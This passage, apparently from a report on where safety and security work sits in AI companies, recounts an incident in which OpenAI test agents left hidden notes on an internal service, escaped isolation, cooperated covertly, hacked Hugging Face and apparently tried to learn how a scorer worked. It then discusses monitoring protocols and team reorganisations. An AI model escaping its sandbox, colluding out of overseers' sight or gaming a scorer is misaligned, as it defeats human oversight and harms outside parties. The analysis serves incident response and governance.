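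Safety, security and machine-learning staff also differ in their attitudes to disclosure. When security engineers discover a flaw, they routinely tell the software's maker, keep quiet while the maker repairs it, and publish later. An alignment researcher may want to publish strange behavior quickly and in detail, because other companies' models may behave the same way and no software maker can issue a patch for it. Training staff may worry that those details would reveal how they train their models. All three attitudes are reasonable, but a security engineer who restricts an investigation to a few colleagues may shut out the researcher who could explain what the model was doing.

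### A lead for each shared task

All three groups share responsibility for several problems. For each one, a company should name a lead, who is contacted first and is accountable for the outcome, and a supporting team that must help. In the experiment with teams of AI agents, making one agent responsible for safety worked better than telling every agent that it was responsible. The table shows a suggested division for a developer.

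| Task | Lead | Support | What the supporting team adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Security | Training staff and safeguards team | How researchers use the weight files, and which customers seem to be copying the model through its answers |
| Manipulated inputs, such as hidden instructions in an email | Product security | Training staff | Which manipulations the model still obeys |
| Poisoned data | Training staff who manage the data | Security and alignment | How the data got in, and whether it changed the model's behavior |
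| Misuse by customers | Safeguards team | Security | Which accounts belong to the same attacker |
| Agents that exceed their permissions | Security until the agents are under control, then alignment | Training staff | Broken tasks, faulty rewards and earlier versions of the model |

The people who manage the data are more likely than security staff to notice that an attacker has poisoned it, even though attacks might seem to be security's responsibility. They know where the data came from and what it normally looks like.

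The last task needs two leads because the work changes. The first hours are spent cutting off access and preserving the logs, which security engineers do routinely. Afterwards, the company has to find out why the agents did it and whether they would do it again, so restarting them should require the alignment lead's approval. Otherwise, the company may restart them as soon as the security team has fixed the vulnerability they used.

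### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a well-documented example of this problem. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the events in the table. The last column is a judgment about who else needed the information.

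| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at OpenAI | Who else needed to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs left notes for one another on an internal service that supplied software packages, and later used it to reach the internet | An internal team saw some of this late in the month | Security, because the isolation had failed; training staff, because the reward might be encouraging it |
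| June 27 | A security tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as a message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Alignment researchers, to ask why isolated agents were cooperating |
| July 5–7 | The service had failed under the agents' activity; responders found that agents had taken control of it, rebuilt it and blocked the known routes; tests resumed | Leaders of the response knew about the takeover, but not about the message board or what it meant | The leaders themselves, before anyone restarted the tests |
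| July 8–13 | Agents reached the internet again, set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody | Security, the staff running the test, and Hugging Face |
| July 19–20 | A new alarm led OpenAI to the agents and then to the connection with Hugging Face | Security, then teams across the company | Hugging Face, which OpenAI told on July 20 |

OpenAI's technical report doesn't explain the advice on June 27. The responders may have been looking for an outside attacker, in which case tracing the alarm to the company's own test answered their question. An alignment researcher would have seen a problem in the same finding, because it meant that agents were working together when OpenAI had tried to keep them apart.

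On July 5, the leaders of the response still didn't know about the message board, although an internal team had seen activity on it more than a month earlier and responders had identified it eight days earlier. The security response was otherwise good. Staff removed the exposed credentials, preserved the service's storage for investigation and told the software's maker about the flaw on July 6.

That fixed the flaw but didn't change the model's tendency to look for flaws. The model that later drove the attack had trained during the weeks when agents could use the board and reach the internet. A day after the tests resumed, its agents found another way to leave notes for one another. The security team could have met its own standard for a repair without addressing the alignment problem.

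The staff who ran the test also knew that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. An evaluator could see this as a nuisance that makes scores harder to interpret, while a security engineer who knew that the agents rarely gave up might have seen it as a reason to expect a break-out. OpenAI later found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

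On July 16, Hugging Face announced an intrusion. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data had been affected. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its agents might be responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

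It is easy to judge OpenAI's staff too harshly, because the table shows the warnings without any of the false alarms they dealt with in the same weeks. If the security team had called an alignment researcher about every network scan, the researchers might soon have stopped answering. But a message board shared by agents that were supposed to be isolated is unusual enough to justify a call.

### What the investigators and California say

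Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the agents' part in the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, and the third, from Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

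Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13 and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than steal the answers. They already knew how to produce the answers but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As the researchers understand it, OpenAI's scorer did not check this.

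The reason for the agents' behavior affects what the company should fix. A security team that thinks the agents were trying to get the answers will restrict access to them more tightly. If the agents were trying to fool the scorer, the people who design the tests also need to remove impossible tasks and give agents an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes new training that rewards agents for recognizing a broken task and asking for clarification or stopping.

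The investigation is good evidence about what the agents did, but it can't show whether OpenAI's departments were badly arranged. The agreed scope excluded the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation process and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public, and it limited Wijk and colleagues to thirty extracts of the agents' raw reasoning to protect its intellectual property. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

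California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of it in the preceding weeks, and that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

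These are allegations, and an OpenAI spokesman said the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI's technical report says its own alarm on July 19 began the investigation and details from Hugging Face then supported the connection.

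None of these accounts shows that OpenAI's organization chart caused the break-in. OpenAI blames several causes, including the agents' habits, unknown software flaws and missing monitors. It adds that weaknesses in its process for responding to and escalating early warnings "also contributed to this incident". Separate departments may have made those weaknesses worse, but staff in a single department could also have seen the message board in May and told nobody.

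### One department or two

A company can try to connect safety and security in three main ways. It can merge them into one department, keep two departments with a joint process for incidents, or have two departments report to the same executive below the chief executive. There is little evidence for choosing among these, so it helps to consider what would have happened under each on June 27.

A merged department has one budget and one on-call list, and makes it harder for either side to assume that the other handles misuse. On June 27, it would have helped if the person on call had learned from alignment colleagues what cooperation between agents might mean. But merging the departments doesn't by itself teach security engineers this.

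Merging also risks letting one discipline crowd out the other, as safety once crowded out cybersecurity at medical-device makers. At an AI company, security could crowd out safety, because staff must respond to security alarms immediately but can always postpone alignment research. The merged department would still not include the training staff, who know about the impossible tasks and faulty rewards. A merger makes the most sense at a small company, where the same few people do both jobs.

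An executive to whom all the teams report can settle arguments about money, staff and priorities. For example, the executive could let alignment researchers read security logs, which the head of security might otherwise refuse. Having such an executive would probably not have helped on June 27, because the on-call staff didn't think the matter was serious enough to stop the run and would have had little reason to wake an executive.

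A joint incident process has the best chance of changing such a decision, because it can specify whom the person on call should contact. It also lets each discipline keep its own experts and standards. Its weakness is that somebody first has to recognize an incident, so the triggers should describe events that a tired engineer can recognize without understanding their significance, such as "agents from separate runs exchanged messages" or "an agent reached the internet from a closed test".

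OpenAI says in a technical report that misaligned behavior doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing it may take people from alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behavior). The company is adding a protocol for such behavior to its existing response plan. The protocol will define which events people must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop an activity or approve restarting it.

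OpenAI has also connected software that monitors models' reasoning to a system that alerts security and research staff. The company aims to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, the system pages people at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. People who would like to continue therefore bear the burden of proof, as the Columbia board wanted.

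An hour would have been fast enough in July, when about two and a half days passed between the first note on the new message board and the first theft of Hugging Face's credentials. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. It made that estimate after improving the monitors with the incident in mind, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well they would catch a different kind of attack. Faster agents may also leave less time, and OpenAI is working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers.

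People have to settle some conflicts between safety and security when they design a system, because a process that begins with an alarm comes too late. For example, if the power fails, a fire-safety engineer wants an electronically locked door to open so that people can escape, while a security engineer wants it to stay locked so that burglars can't get in. Working together, they can choose a door that always opens from the inside but stays locked from the outside.

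OpenAI's test involved a similar conflict. The evaluators had a good reason to switch off the safeguards that block cyberattacks, because those safeguards would have kept them from measuring what the model can do. But a monitor that only alerts a person doesn't block anything. Before the break-in, OpenAI used such monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It now requires them for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. A developer could prevent similar gaps by requiring evaluators to tell the security team before they switch off a safeguard and to agree with that team on what will stay on.

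A large developer should probably keep separate safety and security departments, give them a joint incident process that includes the training staff, and put a common executive over them if they keep fighting over resources. It also needs one record of strange model behavior that all three groups can search. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones for the model's "motives" and their origins in training. If OpenAI's staff had kept such a log, the leaders investigating the failed service on July 5 could have searched for its name and found the observations from May and June.

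## What frontier AI companies have done

Between them, the largest AI developers have tried most of the structures described so far, and OpenAI alone has tried several. The developers' published safety frameworks explain who approves a release, but usually not who manages the people who test the model. Much of what outsiders know about reporting lines comes from leaked memos and former employees, so it covers some companies better than others and soon goes out of date.

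### Who approves a release

The table gives a date for each arrangement, because the company may have changed it since.

| Company | Who manages safety research and evaluations | Who decides on a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The head of safety, under a vice president of research and safety (July 2026) | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal committee; the board can reverse the decision (April 2025) |
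| Anthropic | The chief science officer for alignment research (May 2024); the policy division for the Frontier Red Team (September 2025) | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer (October 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | Managers inside the lab that builds the models (April 2024) | One of several review councils (February 2025) |
| Meta | Mostly the generative AI group, after Meta split up its Responsible AI team (November 2023) | Senior decision-makers whom its framework does not name (February 2025) |
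| xAI | Nobody separately, since safety is everyone's job, according to Elon Musk (February 2026) | Unclear |

The frameworks list security measures too, but they don't say whom the head of security reports to.

OpenAI's internal committee is the Safety Advisory Group. Under the company's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the group reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and advises whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive can release the model against the group's advice, though a committee of the board can review that decision and the board can reverse it.

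The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came closer to requiring a sign-off. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. The officer also received employees' reports of policy violations by the company and had to tell the board about serious cases. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

From October 2024 the officer was Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, so he had to approve models that came out of research he helped lead. The arrangement set out in the EU's Code of Practice keeps those two jobs separate. But Kaplan could understand a disputed test result without relying on anyone's summary, which NASA's safety staff often couldn't.

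Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, led in 2025 by cofounder Shane Legg, advises on the most severe risks. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, reviews projects more generally. When a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, one of these councils or a Google-wide council must accept the case for the model's safety before general release. Councils make it harder for one executive to approve a model alone, but they can also leave no individual accountable for the decision.

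OpenAI added an earlier checkpoint in 2026. According to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its Astra model had to pass an alignment evaluation before the company could use it more widely internally. A check at this stage is sensible because the models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested internally, and nobody had asked to release them. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, doesn't say who judges whether a model has passed, and he acknowledges that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules".

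Outsiders can't always check a company's safety testing. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it said its external red-teaming had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked every verified severe cyber jailbreak. But the UK government's AI Security Institute had not been able to test those final safeguards properly. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe.

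### OpenAI's separate teams

OpenAI began with separate teams. In July 2023 it announced Superalignment, a team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had pledged 20 percent of its existing computing resources to the problem, which it hoped to solve within four years.

In October 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Preparedness to deal with catastrophic risks, including nuclear threats (Roth, 2023, *OpenAI forms new team to assess ‘catastrophic risks’ of AI*). By December, it had given up looking for a new head of trust and safety. According to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), it replaced that division with Superalignment, Preparedness and a third team, Safety Systems, which handled the safe deployment of current models.

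On paper, Superalignment was an unusually strong safety team. It had its own managers, including one of OpenAI's most senior scientists, and a public pledge of computing power, the resource researchers most needed. But the New Yorker later reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, and on the oldest hardware. The team would have had difficulty enforcing the pledge, because it covered four years without setting yearly amounts, so a shortfall in the first year would not clearly have broken it.

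Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time, so he evidently didn't think computing power was the whole problem.

By August 2024, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left, according to an estimate that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave Fortune (2024). OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo had resigned over similar concerns, so he wasn't a neutral observer, but Fortune also named people who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman.

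OpenAI later broke up two smaller groups. One was the AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, OpenAI disbanded the team in October 2024 and moved its members to other teams as senior adviser Miles Brundage resigned after more than six years. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving.

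The Mission Alignment team, which was meant to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, lasted little longer. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it. By February 2026 OpenAI had moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam left in July. The team was small and had no defined role in launches, so it could not have stopped many of them, and disbanding it probably changed less than disbanding Superalignment.

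OpenAI's Preparedness team survived, but its leaders kept changing. Aleksander Mądry, who set it up, moved to a different research role in 2024 (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*). Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a later head, left the job in spring 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare applications team. OpenAI told Obsolete that it had meanwhile consolidated governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. Dylan Scandinaro took over Preparedness in February 2026 and had lost the title by August. Agarwal left the company in July.

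A head of Preparedness who stays for six months has barely learned whom to call when a result looks wrong, and is poorly placed to challenge the head of product. By comparison, the standard term for the director of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program is eight years.

### Moving safety under research

In July 2026 OpenAI integrated its safety teams more closely with research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title changed from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Saachi Jain became his interim replacement and reported to Glaese, according to Zeff, who saw Chen's memo and reported on it for WIRED.

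Chen argued that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner after training, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety." Chen told WIRED that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

This is a good argument, because specialists in separate teams have often arrived too late to change a design, and faults such as an accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning are easiest to find from inside the training pipeline. OpenAI also put its safety teams under Glaese, who came from alignment research, rather than under someone who had only worked on making models more capable.

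The objection is that one executive now answers for both research progress and safety. If evaluators want to hold up a training run and researchers want to continue, Glaese can settle the dispute quickly, but it may never reach anyone above her. That depends on whether the evaluators have the right to escalate it, which isn't clear from the reporting line alone. An interim head is also in a weak position to press such a dispute, although by August OpenAI was calling Jain its head of safety, without "interim".

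According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader. The company had evidently not settled on a structure.

OpenAI still slowed some of its work under the new arrangement. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which the company published on August 18, 2026, reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it studied smaller ones. It also prioritized safety and alignment work when moving projects to newly secured computing environments. Monitoring increased the computing power needed for the work it covered by an estimated 20 percent.

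A company that had stopped caring about safety would be unlikely to make such expensive decisions. But OpenAI made them after its models had attacked another company, and after early evidence that Astra might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capabilities in the company's Preparedness Framework. A separate safety department might have secured the same pause in those weeks.

### The dispute over Preparedness

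In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this on August 18, telling several outlets, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

In both accounts, senior people are in charge of separate subjects, as Constantin (2026) points out in a note added to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* after OpenAI's denial. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Scandinaro is no longer head of preparedness, and Engadget wrote in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) that it understood this to be the only change to the team.

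The disagreement is about whether a team still exists. The Financial Times described the subject leads as senior staff within existing teams and had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added the note. Engadget, which had repeated the claim, apologized for inaccurate information. Other outlets kept presenting the claim as fact, including Fame Systems in *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026).

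The two accounts could both be roughly true. If three leads manage their own specialists and share only Jain as a manager, an insider might say that the team is gone, while a spokesperson might say that it has three strong leaders. If OpenAI's account is right, the work is not dispersed in the sense used here, because the leads still report to a central head of safety rather than to product managers.

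It would be more useful to know who assesses a model as a whole. A model might fall just short of the limits for both hacking and improving AI systems, yet be dangerous because it can do both. When OpenAI had a head of preparedness, noticing such combinations was somebody's main job. Now it seems to fall to Jain, who also runs the rest of the safety teams. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by naming the person who writes the combined assessment.

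### Three dismissals and a resignation

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (2026).

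The three replied on October 8 in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking to the press and say they believe that they stayed within the mandates of their jobs. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
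- Wang says the stated reason was access to an executive's email. By her account the company had given her that access for recruiting, she had asked the IT department to remove it, and she reported the matter within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.
- Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. The letter says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

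Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence about individuals that it can't publish, and the three have an obvious interest in having their version believed. Both sides agree that the dispute concerns how employees handled information. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way.

Korbak's job was to link OpenAI with METR, an outside evaluator, and its unclear limits made it riskier. A written list of what he could tell METR would have protected him if he kept to it, and would have given OpenAI a much clearer case against him if he did not. The letter asks OpenAI to set out such rules for everyone and to keep Altman's public commitment of September 12 to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.

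The letter says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. No survey has tested this, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI acted properly, because employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure they won't do the same thing.

An earlier dismissal was just as hard to judge from outside. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, saying she had discriminated against a male employee. Beiermeister called the accusation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised, CNN (2026) reported.

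David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, explained his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3. He objected to the culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and called for the rigor of a nuclear plant.

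Robinson's main argument is that OpenAI's method of releasing a model, watching for problems and improving the safeguards "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

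The reply doesn't really answer him, since he objects to the method of improving steadily after each failure. OpenAI could say that nobody can foresee every fault in a new kind of system, so some learning from failure is unavoidable. The disagreement is about how much damage the next failure could do, and having a safety team report to a different vice president would not resolve it.

Robinson also noted that after three and a half years he was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. This is partly because the company has hired rapidly, but it still means that few of its staff remember why it adopted a given safeguard.

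### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's main competitors also keep safety researchers close to the people who build the models, although some of OpenAI's critics treated the move under research as a demotion for safety. When Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, TechCrunch wrote that he would report to Kaplan, the chief science officer. In April 2024 Google moved its responsible-AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind, saying, much as Chen did, that the teams would be nearer to where the models are built.

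Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests whether Claude models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In September 2025, Fortune reported that the team belonged to the policy division under Jack Clark, a cofounder. It was therefore outside the training organization, and its members' promotions presumably didn't depend on a launch date. But a policy division wants results that interest governments, which might tempt the team to favor striking demonstrations over dull tests. Separate groups handle security and misuse by customers.

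Anthropic has faced complaints like those at OpenAI despite these arrangements. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, resigned in February 2026 with a letter that mentioned constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma's worries extended well beyond AI, and he planned to study poetry, so his departure is weak evidence about Anthropic's management. Even so, his language was much like that of people who left OpenAI, which had a different structure.

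### Meta and xAI

Among the large companies, Meta went furthest in dispersing a central responsible AI team. In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had split up its Responsible AI team, moving most members to the group that builds generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI and that the former members would keep supporting that work across the company. It had made a similar promise when it disbanded its Responsible Innovation team.

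In August 2025, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal chatbot rules, which allowed the chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those passages erroneous and removed them.

Reuters also reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document containing those rules. Meta still had central reviewers after it broke up the Responsible AI team, so the breakup doesn't fully explain the rules, although a central team might have objected to them. Several approvals can fail together, as they did here, perhaps because each reviewer trusted the others to catch the worst lines.

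In February 2026, after a reorganization left xAI with no visible safety department, Elon Musk wrote that safety was everyone's job and that separate safety departments were powerless and existed to reassure outsiders.

Musk's criticism of powerless safety departments is fair, and many of the responsible-AI specialists whom researchers have interviewed would agree with it. His remedy of shared responsibility is much less convincing, because it left gaps among both the AI agents that Srinivasan and colleagues tested and the dashboard developers whom Türpe and colleagues followed. A company could instead address his criticism by giving its safety department some power.

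xAI's chatbot, Grok, has been prone to producing antisemitic comments, as CNN noted. That is a poor advertisement for the approach, but Musk also wanted a chatbot with fewer restrictions than its rivals, and a safety team that reported to him might have had to accept that aim.

### What can be blamed on the structure

OpenAI had separate teams for several years and then put safety under research, but the Hugging Face break-in can't be used to compare the two arrangements. News of the reorganization came out on July 10, 2026, when agents had already returned to the internet and were on their way to Hugging Face. The first warnings dated from May, under the old arrangement, so the break-in can't be blamed on the merger. It also doesn't show that separate teams cause such failures, since OpenAI traced this one to several technical and procedural faults.

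In the same months, OpenAI was preparing to go public, and its president, Greg Brockman, was building a leadership team that he hoped would overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The heads of safety and ethics left within weeks of the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer. One source told Axios that the company was clearing out underperforming leaders. If OpenAI's safety work gets better or worse in 2027, the new people and the commercial pressure could explain the change as plausibly as the new reporting line.

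Comparing companies doesn't separate these causes either. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and now OpenAI all keep much of their safety research inside the organization that builds the models, but they differ in who founded them, how they earn money and how fast they hire. A count of scandals would partly measure publicity, because OpenAI gets more press attention than its rivals and unhappy former employees are more likely to talk to reporters than contented current ones.

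The cases are better evidence about particular mechanisms. Superalignment had its own leaders and a public promise of computing power, but according to the New Yorker it received only a small fraction of what OpenAI had promised, so separation did not secure its resources. A company that makes such a promise should state an amount for each quarter and let someone outside the research organization check it. Preparedness kept its name but lost its leaders every year or so. Korbak's dismissal, whether or not it was justified, shows why a person who deals with outside evaluators needs written limits before an emergency begins.

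OpenAI's pause in August is the clearest case of a developer making a large sacrifice for safety. The published account explains what OpenAI stopped and why, but omits what would be most useful to someone designing an organization: who first proposed stopping, who objected, and whether the Safety Advisory Group had recommended it before the break-in forced a decision.

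## Where the work sits in companies that deploy other firms' models

Most companies that use AI pay for access to another firm's model and usually can't change how it works inside.

Suppose an insurer builds an assistant on such a model. The assistant reads claims and pays the simple ones, and after a month staff notice that it undervalues water damage. The insurer can't retrain the model, but it has other choices:

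- Permissions: let the assistant propose payments but not make them.
- Data: stop giving it the photographs it misreads, or any customer records it doesn't need.
- Connected tools: disconnect it from email, so that a forged claim can't trick it into sending records to a stranger.
- Monitoring: have an experienced claims handler recheck a sample every week.
- Suppliers: report the fault, ask for notice before the model changes, or buy from another company.
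- Whether to use AI at all: give water-damage claims back to people.

Different departments usually control these choices. IT grants permissions, purchasing signs the contract, and the head of claims decides how much work the assistant gets. The person responsible for AI safety at a deployer therefore needs influence over colleagues who don't think of themselves as working on AI.

How much scrutiny a use of AI needs depends mainly on what the AI can do there. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, makes this point in a framework for its examiners. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. A deployer that scrutinizes only its most advanced models could miss the risk from the simple agent.

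### The usual homes

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024 about how their organizations govern AI. Its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) found that half of AI governance professionals sat in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams, but it found no clear best practice for where to put them.

The survey may overstate the privacy office's share. The IAPP sought responses to its next survey from its own members, according to its *Organizational Digital Governance Report* (2025). If it did the same in 2024, many respondents worked in privacy.

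Each of the usual homes has a blind spot. The table is a judgment about tendencies, and a good department can overcome its own.

| Home | Sees well | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security chief | Attackers, excessive permissions, odd activity in the logs | Harm without an attacker, such as low offers to one group of customers |
| Privacy or legal office | Personal data, contracts, regulators' demands | How the system behaves after launch, especially under attack |
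| Risk department | The size of possible losses, and risks that several products share | Technical faults that product teams leave out of their reports |
| Data-science group | Error rates, poor data, weak tests | Legal duties, and what staff do with the answers |
| Product teams | Users' needs and everyday faults | Dangers that would delay their own launch or that involve another team's product |

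McNamara's *Threat hunters think about AI risk differently* describes the gap between the first two rows. When a healthcare organization buys an AI system to help decide which patients need care first, its governance discussions may cover privacy notices, suppliers and human oversight. Its security team would ask whether an attacker could gradually degrade the system's answers by manipulating its inputs, and whether anyone would notice.

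McNamara, who has worked as a nurse practitioner and as a cyber threat hunter for the US Army, doubts that a human reviewer offers much protection on a busy shift. Care teams can get so used to an AI's recommendation that it becomes the decision. A lawyer could confirm that the hospital has a human reviewer without learning whether that person has time to disagree. This is an opinion piece from the security side, but it raises questions that a privacy office could easily overlook.

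Privacy offices may also be short of staff. ISACA (2026), an association for people who work in IT audit, security and governance, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals and found that the median privacy team had five members, down from eight a year earlier.

A deployer could choose the lead department based on the worst plausible failure. If an agent can move money or change records, the security chief is a reasonable lead. The risk department could lead for systems that decide whom to insure or lend to, and the privacy office for a tool that only summarizes medical files. The data-science group should help with testing, but it's a poor choice to lead if it built the system. Product teams should make most of the repairs, perhaps with help from champions.

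Whichever department leads needs the authority to switch the AI system off and the knowledge to do it. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) covers more than 3,400 people in audit, security, privacy and related jobs. Respondents lacked confidence that their organizations could stop an AI system quickly in a security incident, and were uncertain who would be accountable if a system caused harm.

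### Departments that expect another to own it

One reason for the uncertainty is that departments may not want the job. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose organizations already used AI in their core business. Some said that departments thought another department should handle their AI compliance, and that they saw the paperwork in particular as a distraction from their main goals.

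Ten of the 15 participants wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Ten also said they had to take other companies' compliance on trust, and participants felt that even visiting a supplier wouldn't fully establish whether it complied. Staff in jobs such as marketing tended to hold the supplier or the compliance department accountable, whereas technical staff talked more about weaknesses in the systems. This looks like diffusion of responsibility, which at a deployer can extend to the supplier. The product team may assume that compliance has checked the model, while compliance assumes that the developer has.

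Three participants mentioned AI councils or steering committees with members from several departments, but these can also leave nobody accountable for the result. Participants also said that company bonuses often depended on goals such as getting a system certified, which gave employees a reason to do only the minimum needed to pass.

McCormack and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks and didn't include machine-learning engineers. So the interviews are evidence that departments pass this work to one another, but weaker evidence of how often they do.

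### The factory-gate argument

*Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, a 2026 essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, argues that deployers can't leave safety to their suppliers. It uses the term "factory-gate fallacy" for the belief that safety is finished where the model is made. The author thinks every organization that adopts AI needs people directly responsible for AI safety and security. The author extends this to organizations that avoid AI but work among adopters, because their suppliers and attackers will be using it.

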